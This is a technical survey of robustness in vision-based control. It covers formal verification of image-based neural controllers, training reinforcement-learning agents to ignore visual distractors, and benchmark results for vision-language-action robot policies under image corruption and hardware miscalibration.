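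**Regions of similar images.** *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), describes SEVIN, a method for verifying single decisions. They train an autoencoder on front-camera images from the CARLA driving simulator. This network compresses each image to eight numbers and reconstructs it. Images that call for similar steering form regions in the compressed space. A verifier then checks that the controller steers within the right range for every point in a region, including regions built from images with brightness changes of up to 0.2 or motion blur.

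The proof assumes that replacing an image with its reconstruction barely changes the controller's output, with a target of about 1%. The regions come from samples within two standard deviations of the average, plus a small margin, so unusual images can fall outside them. SEVIN does not follow the car's motion, so a correct steering decision in every region does not prove that the car stays on the road.

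*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) analyzes image-based controllers in closed loop on three simple simulated machines: a cart that balances a pole, a pendulum and a two-link arm. The method divides the scene into objects that rotate or shift as the machine's state changes. The arm's second link, for example, turns by its own angle and moves with the end of the first. DeepG bounds the pixel values of each object. The method then combines the objects into one image and passes that image's bounds through the controller and the equations of motion.

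The result is a set of boxes that contain every state the machine can reach over the next few steps. The boxes grow with time. For the arm, bounding a single 100-by-100 image took 26 seconds. The proof needs exact equations of motion and a scene made of separable objects. It covers uncertainty about where the machine is, but not changes in lighting or blur.

**Sampled starting states and a learned image generator.** In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a generative network to produce an image from the state and a few extra numbers that represent variation such as lighting. They train and verify controllers for simulated aircraft landing, simulated lane following and a small physical race car.

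Their guarantee is probabilistic about the starting state and worst-case about the extra numbers. If a verifier proves safety over a fixed number of steps from V of N randomly drawn starting states, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability of a safe run is at least

V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

If all of 1,000 starting states pass and δ = 0.01, this gives 94.9%. Because every sample passes, the exact calculation used for failure-free test episodes also applies, and it gives a better figure of 99.5%.

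The guarantee assumes that for every state and every real environment, the generator can produce an image within a distance ε of the real one. The verifier adds a norm ball of radius ε around each generated image to cover the difference. Ma and colleagues say that meeting this assumption requires enough training data and a rich enough generator, but no finite set of photographs can confirm that it holds for every environment. For example, mud on the lens would violate it unless the generator had been trained to reproduce that effect.

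The generator's extra numbers have no physical meaning, so their range has to be wide, which loosens the bounds. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) remove these numbers and train a network that draws exactly one image for each state. In tests on a CARLA braking system and three simple simulated machines, the bounds on how well the system met its safety or task requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a generator. For the cart and pole, one of the three machines, the verifier could determine for 91.8% of the starting states whether the pole stays within 12° of upright for 20 steps.

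The proof includes no variation in light or weather. Starting from 20 test states, the braking system's path with the learned camera also differed from its path with the simulator's own images by an average of 4.45% of the state range, and Geng and colleagues give no upper limit on that difference.

### Lighting and weather as bounded parameters

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, come closest to a closed-loop certificate for natural corruptions. Their learned camera model generates an image from the state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each with a stated range. The verifier allows these quantities to take any value in their ranges at every step, so the proof also covers lighting that changes during braking.

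Akinwande and colleagues tested a simulated car that must stop before an obstacle, using a 32-by-32 image and its true speed. They divided the starting conditions, which were distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, into 10,000 cells.

| Learned camera | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Unresolved | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 GPU-hours |
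| Colour, with physical quantities | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 GPU-hours |

The previous best method left 38% of the greyscale cells unresolved. Almost all the unresolved colour cells are ones the verifier had not yet reached.

The large number of unsafe cells does not mean that the controller is poor. The car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs 56.7 m to stop from 30 m/s. No controller could stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting conditions, and the verifier marks a whole cell as unsafe if it finds one failure there.

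The colour result required a simpler network for estimating distance. The original network uses attention, a mechanism that lets each part of an image influence every other part, and verifiers can bound attention only loosely. At its original size, the attention network had an average distance error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for the simpler network. But in about ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 10 cells safe with the attention network, compared with 120 with the simpler one. A builder may have to choose between the more accurate network and the one that is easier to verify.

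Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their learned camera only on simulated images, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces. On unseen colour frames, its typical pixel error was 0.118, which is about 15 brightness steps out of 255 if pixel values run from −1 to 1, or 30 if they run from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues' proposed method for extending the proof to the simulator's own images would require a norm ball at least that large around every image the learned camera produces. A ball of that size would bring back the looseness that the change of variable removed.

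### Combined changes and real fog

Proofs can cover several changes at once, but they are weaker. Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet images against blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together, compared with 61.4% against brightness and contrast alone, over twice the range of each. Splitting each range into intervals also takes much more computation when changes are combined, since twenty intervals each for angle, brightness and blur make 8,000 combinations per image.

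Weather that the model leaves out is not covered at all, and weather that it includes is covered only as far as its formula is right. A common formula for fog in a camera image mixes each pixel with the brightness f of the fog:

y = x·exp(−qr) + f·(1 − exp(−qr)),

where r is the distance to the object in that pixel and q is the density of the fog. If the distances are known, q is a single parameter, and a verifier could certify a range of it.

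Real fog is uneven. Suppose the density is 0.02 per metre for the first 30 m and 0.04 beyond. An object 20 m away keeps 67% of its contrast and one 50 m away keeps 25%, and no single value of q gives both figures. If each object is 0.5 brighter than the fog, the best single value of q still gives an error of about 7 brightness steps. Light scattered from headlights and droplets on the lens would add errors unrelated to q.

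One remedy is to certify the formula together with a small norm ball around each image it produces. Li and colleagues did this for rotations of up to 30° with brightness changes of up to 20%. On CIFAR-10, adding an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.05 lowered certified accuracy from 61.4% to 55.2%. If the error is spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, that radius allows less than a quarter of a brightness step per value, about a thirtieth of the error in the fog example.

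A builder can measure how large the ball would have to be from pairs of photographs of the same scene, with and without the real fault. For each pair, the builder searches for the parameters that bring the transformed clean image closest to the faulty one. The remaining difference is the error that the formula misses. If it is larger than any radius the verifier can certify, the evidence for that fault has to come from closed-loop tests.

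## Training pixel-based agents to ignore backgrounds and distractors

A video playing behind a robot can't be described by a few parameters, so certificates for rotation or brightness do not cover it. The video changes most of the pixels in the robot's camera image but leaves its task the same. New colours or a moved camera can have a similar effect. Developers therefore try to train pixel-based agents to respond only to the parts of the image that matter for the task. The main risk is that an agent also learns to ignore something it needs.

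### Why reward does not single out the right pixels

The reward is one number per step, while an image has thousands of pixels. Anything in the image that changes with the agent's progress can predict the reward, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) found that agents playing the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where they earn reward by moving right, can rely on the scoreboard and background. Maps of the pixels that most influenced one agent's actions highlighted the timer and the clouds. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another.

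A simplified version of their linear example shows the cause. Suppose the correct action equals a number s, which the camera shows. The background shows another number, g, which always equals s on the training level. The policy

a = w·s + (1 − w)·g

is then correct for every w, so the reward cannot favour one w over another. On a new level where g = −s, the action becomes (2w − 1)·s. The policy with w = 1 is still correct, the one with w = 0.5 does nothing, and the one with w = 0 does the opposite of what it should. Training on both levels would leave w = 1 as the only solution, which is why varied backgrounds help.

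### Two benchmarks from 2020 and 2021

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated machines, such as a two-legged walker, viewed by a fixed camera against a plain background. Each episode has a maximum return of 1,000. Two extensions of the suite became the standard tests for visual distractions.

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMControl-GB), in which agents train in the plain setting and face four kinds of change only in testing. The table gives returns on the walking task for an agent trained with random cropping (RAD), one that keeps adapting during the test (PAD), and Hansen and Wang's method (SODA).

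| Test level | What changes | RAD | PAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour easy | colours of the machine, floor and background, mildly | 636 | 687 | 811 |
| Colour hard | the same colours, strongly | 400 | 468 | 692 |
| Video easy | a video replaces the sky | 606 | 717 | 768 |
| Video hard | a video replaces the whole background | 56 | 93 | 381 |

The collapse on the last level has a similar cause to the Sonic result. Hansen and Wang found that the older methods tended to rely on features such as shadows, which can correlate with the reward during training but be absent in the test.

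*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) added camera movement to changes in colour and background. Each change has a difficulty setting and can stay fixed during an episode or vary smoothly. The easy level shifts each colour channel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 25 brightness steps), turns the camera by up to 9° and uses four background videos. The medium level doubles all three.

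Agents trained without distractions were most sensitive to the background. Even the best lost half their score when a video made up less than 10% of the background's brightness. Agents also did poorly when trained with the distractions present. With random cropping, the standard algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) averaged 836 on clean images, 270 on the easy level with moving distractions and 89 on the medium level. At the medium level, the agents barely outperformed one whose camera faced away from the scene.

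The changes also compounded. On the easy moving level, the SAC agent kept 72% of its score under camera changes, 80% under colour changes and 75% under background changes. If these effects were independent, the agent would have kept 43% of its score under all three changes together, but it kept 32%.

### Scores in 2026

Those scores are now history. Three recent methods have raised them substantially, though under different rules about what the agent may see before the test:

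- VIBES, from Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, trains with distractions and faces new videos in the test.
- ACO-MoE, from Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, cleans each image before the policy acts. The cleaning network trains on frames with the benchmark's own distractions.
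- VIGOR, from Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, trains on clean scenes and faces seven types of distraction only in the test.

| Test | New method | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting Control Suite, six tasks | VIBES: 701 | SAC with cropping: 270 |
| DMControl-GB, colour hard, five tasks | ACO-MoE: 806 | SGQN (2022): 593 |
| DMControl-GB, video hard, five tasks | ACO-MoE: 797 | SGQN (2022): 590 |
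| Seven distraction types, six control tasks | VIGOR: 778 | DrQ-v2, with random shifts: 626 |
| Seven distraction types, four robot-arm tasks | VIGOR: 132 | DrQ-v2, with random shifts: 41 |

The 270 in the first row is Stone and colleagues' figure for the easy moving level, which suggests that VIBES used the easy level for its comparison, not the medium one. ACO-MoE was trained on the same kinds of distractions it was tested on, so its scores don't show how well it handles unfamiliar ones. VIGOR passes the strictest test, but on the control tasks it leads SRM, an augmentation method from 2022, by only 3.4%. It leads by 44% on the robot-arm tasks, though a few good results raise its average there, and the mean of the middle half of its scores is only 59.

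### Cropping, recolouring and overlays

Data augmentation randomly alters training images so that the agent sees more variety than its simulator provides. In random cropping, the simulator renders a 100-by-100-pixel frame and the agent receives a random 84-by-84 section. The same crop applies to every frame in a stack, so the machine's apparent motion between frames stays correct.

Cropping greatly improves learning on clean images, raising SAC's average from 265 to 836 in Stone and colleagues' tests. But every crop shows the same background, so the agent can still rely on it.

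Stronger augmentations change the content of the image. Random convolution passes it through a network layer with random weights, which alters colours and textures. Random overlay blends the observation o with an unrelated photograph p:

o′ = (1 − α)·o + α·p

Hansen and Wang set the blending weight α to 0.5 and drew the photographs from a collection of 1.8 million scenes. If a limb has brightness 0.8 and the wall behind it 0.2, blending with a uniform grey photograph halves the difference from 0.6 to 0.3. A detailed photograph also adds edges unrelated to the task.

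In SODA, the agent learns its task from images altered only by random cropping. SODA uses these overlaid images only in a second loss, which pulls the encoding of each one (the short list of numbers into which a network's first layers compress an image) towards the encoding of the original.

The choice of augmentation affects which changes the agent can handle. On a task where a cup must catch a ball, SODA trained with random convolution, which recolours the image, scored 892 under new colours but only 539 with video backgrounds. Trained with overlays, it scored 949 under new colours and 875 with video backgrounds, so it transferred well to new colours even though overlays hardly resemble colour changes.

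Augmentation can also remove cues the agent needs. If a driving agent trains with random recolouring, a red traffic light will sometimes look green while the correct action is still to stop, so the agent learns that the light's colour carries little information. Overlays can hide thin or faint objects, and a crop can cut off anything near the edge of the frame.

### Keeping the value targets clean

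Strong augmentation can also prevent an agent from learning its task at all. Value-based agents learn from a target,

y = r + γ·max Q′(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next observation, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the value network. Suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.99, and the copy estimates a value of 50 from the clean next image but 40 or 60 from two augmented versions of it. The target is then 40.6 or 60.4 for the same event, depending on which version the agent happens to draw. Later targets build on these estimates, so the errors spread.

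Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, present a remedy called SVEA, which works as follows:

1. It computes the target from the next image without strong augmentation, which gives 50.5 in the example.
2. It trains the value network to predict this one target from both the clean current image s and its augmented version τ(s), with the loss ½[Q(s, a) − y]² + ½[Q(τ(s), a) − y]².
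3. It trains the policy network on clean images only. The policy still benefits from the augmentation because it shares its encoder with the value network.

In a simulated task where an arm pushes a cube, an agent trained with only random shifts as augmentation succeeded in 76% of training episodes and 26% of episodes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. Applying random convolution to every image cut these rates to 13% and 12%. SVEA used the same convolution and reached 72% and 48%, so it still failed in more than half of the episodes with changed scenes. SVEA does not solve the traffic-light problem either, because its loss assumes that augmentation never changes the value of an action.

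When an agent plans with a world model, a network that predicts how the encoding of a scene will change, an error in the first encoding carries over into every later prediction. VIGOR applies overlays to half of each training batch and trains the model's predictions for several steps ahead to match the encodings of lightly shifted images. When Park and colleagues applied strong augmentation to the whole batch instead, the agent's score on the control tasks was only 48% of VIGOR's.

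### Representations that keep what predicts reward

Augmentation requires a designer to decide which changes do not matter. Bisimulation instead uses the task itself to define this. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to next states that are themselves bisimilar. A graded version measures how far two states are from this ideal:

d(i, j) = maxₐ { (1 − c)·|R(i, a) − R(j, a)| + c·W(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) }

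R(i, a) is the reward for action a in state i, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the next states after action a in states i and j. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d itself, that probability must move to turn Pᵢ into Pⱼ.

Frames A and B show a walker in the same posture, in front of a beach in A and a street in B. If the change of background alters 90% of the pixels in an 84-by-84 image by 0.3 each, the ℓ2 distance between the frames is about 24. Their bisimulation distance is zero. Every action earns the same reward in both frames, so the reward term is zero and d(A, B) = c·d(A′, B′), where A′ and B′ are the next frames. These also differ only in background, so the same step can be repeated. After n steps, d(A, B) equals cⁿ times a bounded number, and this product approaches zero as n grows, so d(A, B) must be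 zero.

Now take frame C, with the same beach but a walker that has fallen. Suppose that, whatever the action, the upright walker keeps earning 0.8 per step and the fallen one earns nothing. With c = 0.9,

d(A, C) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × d(A, C),

which gives d(A, C) = 0.8. A and C have nearly identical pixels but are far apart in this measure.

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a training method, deep bisimulation for control (DBC). It trains the encoder on pairs of observations from the agent's experience so that the distance between their encodings matches the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the predicted next encodings. In a simulated highway task, the DBC agent drove an average of 179 m, compared with 123 m for SAC trained directly on the images.

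DBC did much worse in a later test by Freed and colleagues, averaging 68 on the Distracting Control Suite, while DreamerV3, a widely used world model that learns by reconstructing its images, averaged 277. Learning the distance reliably is evidently much harder than defining it. If rewards are zero almost everywhere, for example, most pairs of states look equally rewarding at first, so the loss can pull together states that need different actions.

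VIBES learns an encoding without learning distances. It trains one network to predict the next encoding from the current encoding and action, and a second network to predict it from the full history of images. If the second network predicts better, the encoding is missing useful information, and the loss trains the encoder to restore it. The encoding must also predict the reward. An encoder that kept everything would satisfy both conditions, so VIBES adds a small amount of noise to limit how much information the encoding can hold.

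VIBES made its largest gain on a task where an arm must reach a randomly placed target, scoring 930 against 598 for the best earlier method. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods focus on what the agent can move and so lose the target's position, even though it determines the reward. *CF-JEPA* (2026) suggests the task is also hard because the thin arm fills very little of the image.

These results also show a weakness in a natural solution to the scoreboard problem, which is to vary the agent's actions and see which parts of the observation respond. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses this method and tests agents with distractors that follow the reward, which correlations alone cannot separate from the true state. The method would rule out a scoreboard that runs on its own, but it would also rule out a fixed target that the agent needs.

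A representation learned from reward also discards anything that did not affect the training reward. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues note that an encoder trained for walking will not help a robot pick up objects, because objects have no effect on the walking reward. Similarly, an agent trained on a motorway without traffic lights gets no training signal to encode them.

### Masks and pretrained encoders

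ACO-MoE uses a mask to remove the background before the policy sees the image. To build it, Fang and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the relevant objects in clean frames, with phrases such as "orange stick figure", and a segmentation model mark the matching pixels. A smaller network learned from these examples to repair damaged frames and predict the mask. It replaces everything outside the mask with a constant colour.

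The mask matters more than the repair when the background is a video. Removing the mask's training loss reduced the average return on the video-hard level by 57%, compared with 11% for the image-repair loss. But the mask deletes anything that the description omits. If the description doesn't include people, the mask erases a person who steps in front of the robot, and no later layer can recover them. *DeGuV* (2025) guides the mask with depth instead of a written description, but the agent still has to learn which pixels it can safely erase.

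Pretrained encoders learn which visual features to represent from large collections of ordinary photographs. *GIRL* (2026) uses DINOv2, whose summary of an image reportedly changes little when the background changes but sharply when the machine's posture does. The builder does not need to label images or supply distractions. However, the encoder learned to separate foreground from background without being trained on the task. A small target marker may have little effect on its summary, and a robot that navigates by distant landmarks needs the background.

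### Transfer from distractions to camera faults

Agents that ignore new backgrounds may still fail when the image is damaged, because blur and darkness also affect the pixels that show the machine itself. Fang and colleagues tested several augmentation methods under rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and compression. The type of damage changed every five steps on average. Over eight tasks, SVEA averaged 390 and SODA 245. DreamerV3, trained on masked but undamaged images, averaged 562, compared with 769 without damage.

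The methods differ in how well they learn the tasks in the first place, so this doesn't show that augmentation makes agents more fragile. SVEA scored 961 on a task where a finger spins an object and 41 on one where a single leg hops, and DreamerV3 reached only 359 on the hopping task even with undamaged images. The averages also hide near-total failures, such as DreamerV3's fall from 749 to 13 on a running task.

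Adding ACO-MoE raised DreamerV3's average to 730, but the repair network had been trained on the same seven kinds of damage. The average ranged from 536 to 744 under six kinds that were not in the training data.

Pairs of images can reveal whether an agent reacts to the background or ignores cues it needs. Its action should stay the same when only the background differs, but change when only a needed cue differs, such as the position of a target. A builder needs both tests because an agent that ignores everything would pass the first.

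An agent's return in unfamiliar scenes is a better test of whether it ignores backgrounds than the contents of its encodings. Freed and colleagues placed a simulated robot arm in front of 88 indoor scenes and looked up the five most similar encodings for each frame. On a cube-lifting task, these came from frames with the same background 41% of the time for DreamerV3 and 8% for VIBES, against about 1% by chance. Yet DreamerV3 lifted the cube at least as well, with a score of 607 against 562. An agent can therefore encode the background without the background disrupting its actions, at least in scenes like those it trained on.

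## Testing large robot policies with damaged images and misaligned hardware

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) carry out many tasks from written instructions, while each agent in the background tests learned only one task. A VLA usually learns from recordings made on a particular robot. If the calibration later drifts or someone bumps a camera, the robot no longer matches those recordings, even if every image is sharp. Recent tests cover both damaged images and altered hardware.

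### From camera images to motions

A typical VLA works in four steps:

1. A vision encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. A small network called a projector converts these lists into a form that a language model can process.
3. The language model combines them with the instruction and, in most VLAs, with the arm's reported position.
4. An output network produces a short series of motions, called a chunk.

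OpenVLA-OFT, a widely tested VLA, outputs eight motions per chunk, and the robot carries out all eight before the model receives new images. At 20 motions a second, the arm moves for 0.4 seconds based on old images. Most VLAs express each motion as a small change in the hand's position and angle. A separate controller turns these changes into joint movements, using its own joint readings.

In LIBERO, the standard simulated test, a single robot arm performs written tasks such as moving a black bowl onto a nearby plate. It has four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) of ten tasks each. The best models complete over 95% of episodes, so their scores on the unaltered tasks differ little.

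### Eleven changes to the robot

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the LIBERO tasks fixed and changes only the robot's hardware and setup. It tests nine VLAs under eleven kinds of change at five severities, with 500 episodes per condition and 881,500 in all. Across the eight models tested on all four suites, the success rate fell from 93.2% on the unaltered robot to 91.4% at the mildest severity, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the highest.

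The table gives the average success of these eight models at the middle severity.

| Change | Size | Do the images change? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera moved | 20° around the workspace, 20% nearer or farther | yes | 44.8% |
| Scene camera twisted | 10° | yes | 59.6% |
| Robot base moved | 5 cm and 10° | yes | 69.2% |
| Commands rotated by a calibration error | 10° | no | 75.2% |
| Different camera lens | field of view 8° wider or narrower | yes | 77.7% |
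| Wrong control rate | 50 motions a second instead of 20 | no | 78.6% |
| Table raised or lowered (two suites) | 4 cm | yes | 84.6% |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 15% | only close up | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera moved | 4° and 1 cm | yes | 89.0% |
| Commands too strong or too weak | 20% | no | 90.8% |
| Noise in the reported hand position | 1 cm and 2° | no | 93.1% |

The sizes are not measurements of how far real robots drift, so the order depends partly on Cui and colleagues' choice of levels.

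Most of these failures were avoidable. When Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with the calibration error cancelled out, the arm succeeded about as often as on the unaltered robot. In about 5% of the episodes with altered cameras, at least one object the task required was almost always out of the scene camera's view. But OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the Goal suite fell to 23% when the camera was moved by 35°, even though all the required objects stayed in view.

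The large number of episodes makes the averages look more precise than they are. Each suite has only ten tasks, and episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Allowing for this, the 95% interval at the middle severity runs from 74.2% to 78.9%. If all 168,000 episodes at that severity were independent, it would run from 76.5% to 76.9%.

The models also differ in which changes they tolerate. These figures average over all five severities:

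| Model | Unaltered robot | Scene camera moved | Wrist camera moved | Commands rotated | Wrong control rate | All eleven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 74.2% | 67.4% | 75.1% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.3% | 77.4% | 88.4% | 78.1% | 41.9% | 80.8% |
| OFT-Plus | 97.0% | 78.7% | 72.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 59.0% | 73.0% | 67.3% | 66.1% | 76.1% |
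| π0 | 91.9% | 57.5% | 69.5% | 65.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 29.5% | 82.3% | 96.8% | 55.7% | 71.0% |
| MolmoAct | 84.5% | 21.5% | 75.8% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 59.5% |
| NORA | 83.8% | 11.6% | 84.0% | 46.0% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LingBot-VA (Long suite only, no table change) | 95.0% | 40.8% | 70.9% | 76.4% | 31.8% | 69.7% |

X-VLA has the highest success on the unaltered robot but ranks sixth of the eight fully tested models when the hardware changes. Moving the wrist camera does not reduce NORA's success, because NORA does not use that camera.

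### Errors in the report and errors in the motion

Noise in the reported hand position hardly affected success for most of these models because they locate the arm from the images. π0.5 kept its full success rate even at the highest severity, with errors of about 5 cm. NORA and MolmoAct do not take the reported position as input. X-VLA depends on it because it outputs target positions for the hand, and its success rate fell from 97.6% to 77.7%.

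Position noise does far more damage in the controller than in the policy's input. OpenVLA-OFT completed 96.0% of Spatial episodes with 2 cm of noise only in the position reported to the policy, but 47.0% with the same noise in the controller's own estimate of the arm's position. With 1 cm of noise in the controller's estimate, it completed 89%, and with 5 mm there was no visible loss. The controller test covers one model and one suite, with 100 episodes per noise level. A faulty joint sensor would usually corrupt both the reported position and the controller's estimate, so a builder who injects noise only into the policy's input will underestimate the harm.

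A constant error can be worse than random noise. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added errors to π0's motion values on LIBERO, which are on a scale from −1 to 1. Random errors of up to 0.04 reduced success from 96.0% to 63.5%, but a constant offset of 0.03 reduced it to 23.0%.

X-VLA's target positions help when a calibration error rotates the commands. Suppose the hand has to move 10 cm and the error is 10°. A chunk of small changes ends

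2 × 10 cm × sin(5°) ≈ 1.7 cm

from the target, and the model can correct this only when it receives new images. With a fixed target position, the controller recomputes the remaining distance at every step, so the error keeps shrinking. This probably explains why X-VLA kept 96.8% success under rotated commands, although its training data and chunk length also differ from those of the other models.

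Sending commands more slowly than in training makes the arm overshoot. At 20 commands a second, the arm completes only about 17% of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so the models learn to command large movements. At 5 commands a second, it completes about 64%. When one chunk of commands was replayed at the slower rate, the hand travelled 17.4 cm instead of 4.8 cm. Average success across the eight models fell to 15.3% at 5 commands a second. For OpenVLA-OFT, allowing four times as long to finish raised success only from 10% to 21% of its normal level, but providing new images every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80%.

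Cui and colleagues left late commands out of the benchmark, although these were the most destructive fault in their pilot tests. A delay of 0.4 seconds cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. They reasoned that software can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before requesting a new chunk of actions. That works in LIBERO because objects stay where they are, but it would not help a robot that has to catch something.

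### Training on altered scenes

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies the scene camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of instructions, the lighting, the background, the object layout and the image noise. OpenVLA-OFT had an average success rate of 69.6%, with 93.3% under new backgrounds, 75.8% under image noise, 56.4% with the camera moved and 31.9% from new starting poses. The original OpenVLA averaged 15.6%.

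Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports overall scores of 87.8% for its ΔWAM model and 85.7% for π0.5. ΔWAM scored 96.2% from new starting poses. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 completed 96.8% of ordinary LIBERO episodes and, without extra training, 80.0% of 10,030 altered ones.

High scores on these altered scenes do not carry over to other hardware faults. OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT with further training on the changes in *LIBERO-Plus*. In tests by Cui and colleagues, the extra training raised the success rate from 59.0% to 78.7% with the scene camera moved and from 70.1% to 86.7% with it twisted. The two models differed by at most about one percentage point on rotated commands, wrong control rates and the other changes that do not alter the images. The training also did not help with a moved wrist camera, because it had varied only the scene camera.

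Cui and colleagues also retrained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with altered cameras. The retrained model handled camera changes better on the suites that supplied most of the replays, but it handled faults in the motion no better than before. In one version, the success rate on the unaltered Long suite fell to 69%.

### Damaged images

*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLAs on LIBERO with up to 19 kinds of image damage, at severities 3 to 5 out of 5. The table shows success on the Object suite at severity 5.

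| Image damage | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 98.4% | 99.4% | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Brightness | 29.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| JPEG compression | 5.8% | 91.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 97.4% |
| Fog | 0.4% | 59.2% | 97.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% |
| Low contrast | 0% | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 21.2% | 58.4% | 0% | 64.8% |
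| Motion blur | 0% | 3.8% | 34.8% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Gaussian blur | 0% | 4.6% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Average of 18 kinds | 2.7% | 52.8% | 76.4% | 29.3% | 70.2% |

Every model failed under the strongest Gaussian blur. At severity 3, π0.5 completed 88.8% of Object episodes, StableVLA 84.4%, OpenVLA-OFT 53.0%, VLA-Adapter 28.0% and OpenVLA none. Brightness changes had almost no effect on four of the five models, as with π0.5 in the battery-insertion test.

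The ranking also depends on the task. On the Spatial suite at severity 5, π0.5 completed no episodes under Gaussian blur, while OpenVLA-OFT completed 46.6% and StableVLA 49.4%.

The published 8.2% success rate for π0.5 under brightness changes at severity 3 on the Goal suite is probably a misprint, because the model's success rate is about 97% at both higher severities. If the true figure is 98.2%, the model's average for that suite and severity rises from 87.2% to 92.2%.

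### Restoring the image before the policy sees it

Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs*, place a repair network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), between the camera and an unchanged VLA. They train it on pairs of clean and damaged images with the loss

L = 10·L₁ + L_SSIM + 0.05·L_adv.

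L₁ is the average pixel error, and L_SSIM penalises differences in local brightness, contrast and structure. L_adv penalises restored images that a second network can distinguish from clean ones, which discourages blurry results.

The table gives success on the Long suite, including results for SmolVLA, a much smaller model.

| Image damage | π0.5 | π0.5 with CRT | SmolVLA | SmolVLA with CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
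| None | 90% | 89% | 43% | 33% |
| Black square in the centre | 65% | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Gaussian noise | 87% | 79% | 13% | 4% |
| Black lines over 20% of the image | 62% | 89% | 1% | 15% |
| Black lines over 50% of the image | 2% | 87% | 0% | 3% |
| Water drops | 68% | 87% | 11% | 15% |

CRT restores almost all the performance that π0.5 loses to the black lines, but makes the model worse under Gaussian noise. SmolVLA does worse with CRT even on clean images, apparently because it is sensitive to the small changes that restoration introduces. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching CRT on only when the system detects damage.

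CRT was trained and tested on the same five kinds of damage and the same tasks. This matters most for the black square, which completely removes part of the image. The network has to fill the gap using the surrounding pixels and what it learned about these tasks, so in an unfamiliar scene it could draw a plausible object in the wrong place.

### Training against the most harmful change

RobustVLA, the method of Guo and colleagues, retrains the VLA itself. For each batch, it picks one kind of change to the images or instruction and trains the model to output the same motions as without the change. The choice goes to the change i with the highest value of

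rᵢ + α·√(ln n / nᵢ),

where rᵢ is how much the change raises the training loss, n is the number of batches so far, nᵢ is how many of them used change i, and α is set to 1. Suppose that after 100 batches, blur has r = 0.5 and 50 uses, while dead pixels have r = 0.3 and 5 uses. Blur scores 0.80 and dead pixels score 1.26, so the method picks dead pixels. It therefore concentrates on harmful changes but keeps returning to rarely tried ones.

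RobustVLA also trains on worst-case errors in the recorded motions and on worst-case pixel errors of up to 8/255, so it is partly an adversarially trained agent. With π0 as the base model, average success over 17 kinds of disturbance rose from 62.6% to 76.6%. Success rose from 20.8% to 93.8% with dead pixels and from 73.3% to 94.4% with rotated images. On undamaged input, it fell from 96.0% to 95.5%. Training with randomly chosen changes and without the worst-case errors gave an average of only 61.8%.

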